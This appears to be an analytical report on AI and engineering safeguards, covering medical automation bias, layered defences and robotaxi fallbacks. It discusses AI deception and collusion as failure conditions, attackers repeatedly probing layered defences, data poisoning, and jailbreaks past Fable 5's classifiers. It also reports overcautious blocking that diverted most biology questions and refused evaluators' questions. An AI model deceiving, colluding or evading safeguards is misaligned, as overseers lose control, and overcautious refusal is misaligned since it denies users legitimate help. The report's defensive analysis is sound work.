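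The pathologists also rejected some correct predictions. In 15 readings, the model correctly identified a cancer but the pathologist chose a less serious diagnosis, usually despite a high confidence score.

### When people reject correct advice

Too little trust also reduces the value of a second opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check first readings by either software or other radiologists. The four radiologists removed 193 of 394 false alarms, but found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it.

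When the first reading was wrong, the radiologists were more likely to correct it if it came from the software, mostly because they removed its false alarms. But they dismissed 13 cancers that the software had correctly marked, and none that a human first reader had marked. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the software read first and 85.0% when a person did, because the software raised more false alarms. One of the researchers is affiliated with the software's maker. Cancers were also far more common in this sample than in screening, which may have made the readers more alert.

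The same distrust appeared in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women. The software read each mammogram separately from the radiologists, and a group of radiologists discussed any case that either had flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the group recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software and 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the software had cancer, and 3.4% of those flagged by a single radiologist did. Every 1,000 flags from the software alone therefore led to about ten cancer diagnoses, compared with about five per 1,000 from a single radiologist. The group may have dismissed other cancers that only the software had flagged, but checking this requires data on interval cancers.

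Open-ended diagnosis gives a reviewer even less to check against. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an older language model, scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Either the physicians could not reliably tell when to accept its answer or they did not ask it the right questions, but the trial did not establish which.

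### Does the backup lose skill?

Regular use of AI may also make people worse at taking over when it fails. The only direct evidence Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI helps them find adenomas while it is running. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it.

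A Polish study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The introduction of AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

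The cause is uncertain. Once a centre has AI, the patients doctors still examine without it may differ from earlier ones, and the season or other changes at the centres could also have affected the results. The study does not show whether any loss of skill lasts or happens in other specialties. If the effect is real, a hospital whose AI system breaks down would have a weaker fallback than before it bought the system.

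### Remedies for over-reliance

Recording the reviewer's judgement before the AI's answer appears is one way to keep the two separate. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a German study that used a partial version of this. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software had classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The study followed 260,739 women whose examinations at least one radiologist read with AI support, and 201,079 whose examinations both radiologists read without it.

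The software showed 2,233 of these alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women had cancer. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, at a similar recall rate. This is encouraging, but radiologists chose when to use the software, and some of the researchers worked for its maker. The study did not compare this order with showing radiologists the alerts from the start, so it cannot show how much the order contributed.

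The same software labelled 59% of the examinations in the AI group "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, so radiologists saw this result before reading the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. Among examinations that the software classified as normal, radiologists found about 13 cancers per 100,000 when they could see the label and 23 per 100,000 in the control group, where they could not. This difference is consistent with automation bias, but the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists may have chosen the AI viewer for easier cases.

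ScreenTrustCAD hid the software's results from radiologists until the group discussion. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that one radiologist plus the software found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). Trust is still a problem when the radiologist and the software read separately, because somebody must decide what to do when they disagree.

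Other remedies have weaker support. RSNA's account of the Dratsch experiment suggests showing the AI's confidence, explaining how it reasons and making users feel accountable, but the experiment tested none of these. The French pathologists could see confidence scores, but the less experienced ones ignored them. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up alert for low-confidence answers instead. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, telling readers whether a first opinion came from a person or from software raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%.

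Doctors trained in the use of AI can still be misled by a model's errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received language-model advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and it reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

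Sánchez proposes that hospitals check for a loss of skill by regularly testing how well their staff work without AI. He also suggests tracking how often doctors overrule the AI, although a low rate could mean either that they accept everything or that the AI is rarely wrong. Neither measure has yet had a prospective trial.

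## Do layered safeguards hold against shared weaknesses and deliberate attack?

A hospital that has a doctor check a model's output uses two layers of protection. Developers of AI agents and chatbots often use more, because no single safeguard is reliable enough. Extra layers greatly reduce accidental failures when their weaknesses differ, but they help much less when the layers all share a weakness or when an attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

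### The Swiss cheese model

Safety engineers often explain defence in depth with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each protective layer is a slice of cheese, and each hole is a condition under which that layer fails. An accident normally happens only when holes in all the slices line up.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much layering safeguards could help. If ten independent layers each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together in 0.1¹⁰ of cases, or one in ten billion. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time would be far less safe. But if the ten layers always fail on the same cases, the system fails 10% of the time, as often as one layer would alone.

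Even a small shared weakness removes most of the gain from layering. If one condition arises in 1% of cases and defeats all ten layers, the system fails in at least 1% of cases, which is a hundred million times the rate if the layers failed independently. Adding more layers with the same weakness cannot bring the rate below 1%.

A weak layer can therefore reduce failures more than a strong one. Suppose an existing safeguard fails on 5% of cases. Adding a second one that fails on 4% of cases, all of them among those 5%, lowers the system's failure rate to 4%. Adding one that fails on 20% of cases, independently of the first, lowers it to 1%.

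### Do AI safety techniques share failure conditions?

Dung and Mai applied this reasoning to seven techniques meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Three of them fit easily into current training methods. Companies can reward a model for outputs that people rate highly, let another AI system do the rating according to written principles, or have a weaker supervisor train a stronger model.

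The other four differ more from current practice or act on a model's internal workings. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker systems can do, then uses the results to train a stronger system. Representation engineering changes a network's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

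Dung and Mai then listed seven conditions that might make a technique fail. They used arguments and published findings, without running experiments, to judge whether each condition would give each technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The table counts the judgements in their summary.

| Condition | Techniques exposed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |
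| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Systems pretend to share human goals from early in training | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Training for good behaviour generalises dangerously to new situations | 6 | 0 |

The three techniques that fit current training methods share five of these conditions, so Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses but the largest drawbacks, either lower performance or more human labour. Debate and representation engineering look like a promising pair, because only dangerous generalisation threatens both. However, Dung and Mai know of no developer that has used debate on a highly capable general system, and debate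 may not combine well with current training methods.

Some overlap is likely from the start because they looked for general conditions that could affect many kinds of techniques, and left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which might fail in different circumstances. The cost of safety also differs from the other conditions because it leads developers to skip a technique rather than causing an installed one to fail.

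A more basic objection is that two techniques may not fail together even if the same condition can cause both to fail. Each might fail in a tenth of the cases where AI systems collude, but rarely in the same ones. The table identifies possible common causes but does not measure their strength. Some of the judgements are also inconsistent. For example, the summary lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the accompanying text says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is more useful as a list of things to test than as an estimate of risk.

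Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested layers that check an AI agent's actions. Two language-model checkers added little to each other, but a fixed rule layer and one model checker failed almost independently on the test cases.

### Attackers who search for the gap

Nobody in Yang's experiment adapted the actions to get past the checks. A real attacker could search for a case that every layer misses.

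Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out what repeated attempts do to the arithmetic. If *n* independent layers each fail with probability *p*, a single attempt gets through with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance that at least one of *N* different attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

Three layers that each fail 10% of the time let through one attempt in a thousand, so an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of success. A fourth layer lowers this to 9.5%, and a fifth to 1%. Lohn concludes that a few more layers can offset an enormous increase in the number of attacks. But this is true only if the layers fail independently. If a shared weakness lets 1% of attempts through every layer, 100 attempts give an attacker a 63% chance of success, however many layers there are.

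Learning helps the attacker even more. Lohn also considers an attacker who can work on the layers one at a time and, once past a layer, can always get past it again. This attacker fails an average of *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* times before getting past all *n* layers. The table compares the two kinds of attacker when *p* is 10%.

| Layers | Average attempts without learning | Average failed attempts with learning |
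|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 27 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 45 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 90 |

Each new layer multiplies the first attacker's work by ten but adds only nine failed attempts to the second attacker's. Layers still help against the second attacker if the defender watches for failed attempts. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, an attacker has about a 1% chance of making 90 unnoticed. Lohn calculates that with 15 layers, each taking about 20 attempts to break, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through would stay below 5%. This assumes that defenders repair every broken layer after a detection and that attackers do not share what they learn. Neither assumption is certain to hold when anyone can open a new account or post a working method online.

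### Ensemble defences that later tests overturned

Attackers can make small changes to a picture so that an image classifier gets it wrong. Many defences against these attacks seemed to work until somebody tested them harder. *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (2017) examined three combinations of defences that had worked against attackers who did not know about them, and found that the combinations were not strong against attackers who did.

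Developers of later defences tested them against informed attackers, but often not hard enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated 13 published defences of various kinds, all of which had been tested this way.

The pattern continued with a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines predictions from several layers of one network, using copies of the picture at different resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) repeated the standard test its inventors had used, then ran stronger ones on 100 pictures from each of two datasets.

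| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Under the standard test | Under the strongest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1% | 47.9% | 13.6% |

The standard test had missed most of the pictures on which the ensemble could fail. Attack tests can also overstate a defence's weakness. In the first version of this study, a programming error, which one of the defence's inventors found, allowed larger changes to the pictures than the rules permitted. The corrected results in the table still show that the defence gave little protection.

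Zhang and colleagues count only three approaches that have held up against attack. Developers can train a network on doctored pictures, prove a limit on how much an attacker can achieve, or combine the network's answers on many noisy copies of a picture. The third approach gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Averaging or voting can therefore protect against an attacker if the design limits how many votes one attack can change.

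### A vote that comes with a proof

The clearest example concerns data poisoning, in which somebody adds, removes or alters training examples to make the model misbehave. In an ordinary deep ensemble, every member trains on all the data, so one poisoned example can affect them all. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the data into *k* separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part according to its content alone, so adding or removing an example changes only one part and therefore at most one model's vote.

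Suppose that the winning answer has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂. The most that one changed vote can do is move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. After *ρ* additions or removals, the lead is still at least *n*₁ − *n*₂ − 2*ρ*. If the winning answer also wins ties, it cannot change as long as

*ρ* ≤ (*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2

If it loses ties, its lead must stay at one vote or more, so the limit is (*n*₁ − *n*₂ − 1)/2.

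For example, 50 models might classify a picture with 30 votes for "stop sign", 12 for "speed limit" and 8 for "yield sign", a lead of 18. Nine poisoned examples could at worst produce a tie at 21 votes each, so the answer is safe against nine changes if "stop sign" wins ties and eight if it does not. Altering an existing training picture counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, and may affect two models, so a guarantee against nine changes covers only four altered pictures.

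This proof does not assume that the models fail independently. It holds even if they share other weaknesses, because dividing the training data limits how many models one poisoned example can affect. However, it guarantees only that the poison will not change the answer, so if the models would have misread the sign after training on clean data, the answer will still be wrong.

The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. The table's last column gives the largest number of additions or removals for which at least half of the test pictures still had a correct and provably safe answer. GTSRB contains pictures of German traffic signs, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

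| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Using more parts raises the theoretical maximum of *k*/2 changes, but it also makes the models worse and the leads smaller. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both accuracy and protection. Even the best CIFAR-10 result protects against poison in only nine of 50,000 examples, and its accuracy is 70%, compared with the 94% that Zamyatin and colleagues got from a single, more modern network trained on all the data.

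The method loses more accuracy on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested it on 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 classes. A single network was right on 52.5% of the test pictures, a vote of three on 35.9% and a vote of 16 on 18.3%. A vote of three can withstand at most one change, yet it was almost 17 percentage points less accurate than the single network. Part of the loss may have come from the smaller networks that Wang and Feizi used to save computation.

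Splitting the training data reduces accuracy very little if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn from all the pictures, and only the labels have to be split. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's ensemble reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions on half of the test pictures could withstand 392 changed training labels.

Their proof assumes the worst case, in which one changed label is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. With this information, splitting the training data into 10 parts gave guarantees against up to 26.5% more changed labels than splitting it into 1,000. The main results are for an idealised type of very wide network, but they suggest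 that developers may not need to train hundreds of models.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to language models that choose software tools. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and trained a separate copy of one small pretrained model on each. By voting, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. For the typical test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to force a different valid tool call. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, although running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay.

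All 500 models came from the same pretrained model, so poison in its original training data could affect every vote. The guarantee covers only poisoning of the data that Ghitu and Wicker divided. It does not cover attacks during use, when every model receives the same malicious prompt.

### How developers layer safeguards against misuse

Developers of general-purpose AI have no such proof against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, so they rely on several imperfect layers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company protected Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, used smaller AI systems called classifiers to block harmful exchanges as they happened, and analysed patterns of misuse afterwards.

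The company has published more detail about an earlier set of classifiers for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of checks. The first is a classifier that uses very little compute and screens every exchange by reading the guarded model's internal signals. It passes the exchanges it flags to a second stage, which combines those signals with the output of a separate language model. An exchange is blocked only if both stages flag it, so whatever the first stage misses gets through. To reduce these misses, the developers can let the first stage flag far more exchanges than they would want to refuse.

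In tests on a fixed set of jailbreaks, the internal signals and the separate model appeared to catch partly different cases, and combining them worked better than using either alone. In an earlier comparison, however, one classifier that saw both the request and the reply did better than two classifiers that each saw only one of them. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the single classifier and 13 in 695,000 on the pair. The single classifier's rate was about half the pair's, but it is uncertain because it is based on only two findings.

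Refusals also became rarer. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations and needed 23.7% more computation. The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that did not affect users. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that gave fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because experts outside the testing programme, with considerable effort and automated tools, found such a jailbreak for an earlier two-stage version, although participants in the programme had found none.

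For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted many more false alarms. It set the cybersecurity classifiers to block even requests that were probably harmless, so that a dangerous request would get through only if it looked clearly safe. Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past some of these safeguards. Anthropic said that weaker models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

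Biology users had the most trouble. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with safeguards that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In Anthropic's own tests, an August update reduced these diversions by about 85%. If nearly every biology question had been diverted before, very roughly one in seven still would be. Anthropic continued to divert professional questions in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. The system card for the later Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, but still more than with the less capable Opus 5.

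OpenAI also varies its safeguards with what a model can do. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates that family of models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and describes safeguards adapted to each model. An outside test suggests a different balance between misses and false alarms from the one Anthropic chose. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the strongest model in the family answered 99% of safe biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best models in the same test, with safeguards both inside the model and around it, refused over 90%. The test was done before the release, so the finished product may perform differently.

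Strict safeguards can also make a model harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model.

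## When do safeguards create new hazards?

An overcautious safeguard on a chatbot mostly wastes people's time and withholds useful answers. In a car, an aircraft or a hospital ward, a safeguard can contribute to injuries because it moves or stops a machine or distracts someone others depend on. The danger is greatest when the safeguard acts on the same wrong information as the system it protects, or when one event triggers it in many places at once.

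### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her while pulling over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned. The woman was crossing against the signal when a human driver in the next lane hit her, knocked her into the path of the Cruise car, and fled.

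| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk while both cars accelerate towards it |
| −4.8 | The Cruise software predicts crossing paths for her and the other car, but does not consider a collision |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would avoid her |
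| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode that slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet from its first stop |

Pulling over was a fallback meant to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stopped state, which need not be the safest one available. Leaving the traffic lane would have been sensible after a light side impact, but with a person under the car, the only safe action was to stay still.

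The software chose between the two based on its picture of the collision, which was already wrong. The car's body blocked much of the laser sensors' view of the woman at the moment of impact. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The same perception failure therefore impaired both the driving system and its fallback. A missed lorry would have the same effect in a simplex design whose monitor relies on the driving network.

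The safeguard that finally stopped the car relied on different evidence. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, so the left front wheel spun, and the software detected that the car was not moving as commanded, though it did not identify why. This crude physical measurement limited the harm after a sophisticated one had failed, but it took effect about four seconds after the dragging began. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

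Human help came too late to prevent the dragging. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, even if it blocks the road. He suggests that Cruise's car may not have waited because the public had strongly criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. If so, a remedy for blocked traffic helped to create a new hazard.

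Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. The company stated that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) that closed the investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Cruise has since ceased operations, so the change won't be tested for long on public roads.

Other companies still have to make the same choice. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Ryan McNamara, head of operations at the robotaxi company Waymo, wrote that its cars should pull over after a collision, with or without human confirmation. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica responded less drastically. It stopped in its lane, and a remote assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the curb. The student had minor injuries and had already walked to the curb, so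 this was not the situation that Cruise's software had mishandled.

### The San Francisco power cut

Stopping to wait for a person is safer for one car after a collision, but it becomes a hazard when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

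This worked for several hours. But from about 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. During the outage, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more at which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

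There were more than 1,500 stops, an average of almost two per car, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to that many stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its earlier post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings did not lead to a long stop.

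The minority still caused considerable disruption. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Seven of the incidents blocked public transport. The agency expects that its records omit many incidents because staff gave priority to the emergency.

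Waymo's hotline for first responders was supposed to resolve such blockages. City dispatchers called it 31 times in about five hours, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The safeguard and the means of recovering from its failure had a common cause of failure. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a public hearing in March that the same surge in requests had slowed both its replies to cars and the hotline.

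Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address. Its critics disagreed, and most of their objections concerned management. Koopman told Fortune that the company had lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as problems began. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations and for backup capacity, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, objected to the fallback itself, because a car that merely pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, has arguably not reached a minimal risk condition.

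### Why the backlog grew

A simple model shows how a service that answers within seconds on an ordinary day can leave hundreds of cars standing on a bad one. The numbers are invented. Suppose that 600 cars share 20 remote assistants, each of whom needs half a minute per request, so that together they can answer 40 a minute. Each car normally sends a request after 20 minutes of driving, which makes 30 a minute for the fleet. If requests arrive at random, a car waits about one second on average for a free assistant. At 38 requests a minute the average wait is about 23 seconds. Above 40, the staff can no longer keep up:

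growth of the backlog per minute = requests arriving − requests answered

Now suppose that a power cut makes each car send a request after only 10 minutes of driving. In the first minute about 60 requests arrive and 20 go unanswered. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the backlog eventually levels off at

stopped cars = *N* − *μT*

where *N* is the number of cars, *μ* is the number of requests the staff can answer per minute, and *T* is the number of minutes a car drives between requests.

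| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute at first | Cars stopped | Average time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 30 | About 15 | About half a minute |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 120 | 400 | 10 minutes |

Doubling the requests from 30 to 60 a minute raises the number of stopped cars from about 15 to 200. If the cars' difficulties were independent, the number of requests in a minute would vary around 30 with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so a minute with 60 would almost never occur. During a power cut it is normal, because every car in the area has the same difficulty.

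Waymo's staffing relies on this kind of averaging. *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The assistants return to a general pool after each request, and McNamara describes four centres that can take over one another's work. This protects the service if one centre fails, but it adds no capacity when all four are working and too many requests arrive.

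The model exaggerates by assuming that every car stops until it gets an answer. According to McNamara, the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant replies. The model also leaves out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which Smith noticed in pictures of the outage. This makes matters worse because staff who answer requests strictly in order may help a car that cannot move yet.

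Outsiders cannot replace the invented numbers with real ones. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to reveal how long its cars had blocked traffic.

### Fewer questions or more staff

In the formula, doubling *T* has the same effect as doubling *μ*. A company can therefore halve the number of requests instead of hiring twice as many assistants, and Waymo has mainly chosen to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as having no power, which lets its cars cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. An internal alert warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. Waymo also told the hearing that it had introduced a form of triage, which could help when a car blocks other cars or an ambulance.

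Waymo introduced confirmations by human assistants as a precaution in its early deployment. Removing some confirmations reduces the number of human checks. Whether that makes driving more dangerous depends on how often an assistant's answer prevented a mistake, which Waymo has not published.

A remote assistant's answer can also cause a mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car then sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding.

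Nobody was hurt, five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and the investigation is still open. But the car had stopped correctly before the human check. Its software did not reject the wrong answer, although McNamara told the senator that it could reject advice. A confirmation step helps only if the assistant corrects more errors than they introduce.

### Other shared causes in 2026

The fix for dark traffic lights does not cover other events that affect many cars at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco's gridlock (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The traffic jam drained several cars' batteries, which had presumably been adequate for ordinary traffic, and crews had to tow those cars away.

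Flooding caused the opposite error, in which a car failed to stop. The Next Web describes a Waymo car that detected water on a road, slowed down and then drove in, because its software had no rule requiring it to stop. The water swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and restricted driving when flood risk was high, but another car later entered floodwater in Atlanta. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that the company then suspended service in six cities. A rule that stops cars sooner at water would prevent some of these accidents but probably block more roads during storms.

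*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets on 18 November and caused traffic jams. Waymo reacted earlier than it had before. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. With fewer cars on the road, fewer can stop in the wrong place, so early suspension is a useful defence against shared causes of failure that nobody has listed. It works best against storms, because they are forecast and earthquakes are not.

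### Blocked roads and avoided injuries

Any judgement of these stoppages has to include the injuries that the cars avoid at other times. In September 2026, Waymo published results for more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads, a difference of 841 crashes. The estimated reduction was 95% for crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 93% for injury crashes involving pedestrians.

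The percentages imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had roughly 1,026. According to Waymo's safety data page, there were 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies only about three instead of 58. The comparison for serious crashes is much less certain because it rests on so few, although even a few more would leave a large gap.

The numbers come from the company, but insurance claims support them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population. Compared with recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares crash types instead of rates and notes that the two approaches give consistent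 results. According to Quartz (2026), analysts cite as a limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

At the estimated rate, Waymo's fleet avoided about 12 injury crashes a week in early 2026, when it was driving four million miles a week. On present evidence, that benefit clearly outweighs the harm recorded on 20 December, but the two are hard to compare exactly because crash statistics do not include harms such as a patient waiting 40 minutes longer for an ambulance.

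The average is also a poor guide to the worst day. Avoided crashes accumulate in proportion to miles driven, but stoppages come in clusters and do the most harm when the city is already under strain. Emergency calls in San Francisco were about 40% above average during the outage. A larger fleet would avoid more injuries in ordinary weeks but could block more streets after an earthquake. The good crash record is a reason to keep the cars running, but an emergency plan is still necessary. SFMTA wants regulators to require one scaled to fleet size.

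### Perrow, Sagan and the case against redundancy

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained such events in general terms in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anybody can intervene. Safety devices add parts and therefore interactions. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, for example, a metal plate that designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

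The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents with US nuclear weapons, and in a 2004 article on nuclear security that safeguards can create new hazards. For example, a backup can itself disable the system. Suppose a machine works as long as at least one of its units does. Each unit has a 1% chance of failing without affecting the others and a 0.02% chance of failing in a way that destroys the whole machine, for instance by catching fire. With one unit, the machine fails 1.02% of the time, and with two, only 0.05%. A third unit raises this to 0.06% and a fourth to 0.08%, because the added risk of destruction exceeds the reduction in ordinary failures.

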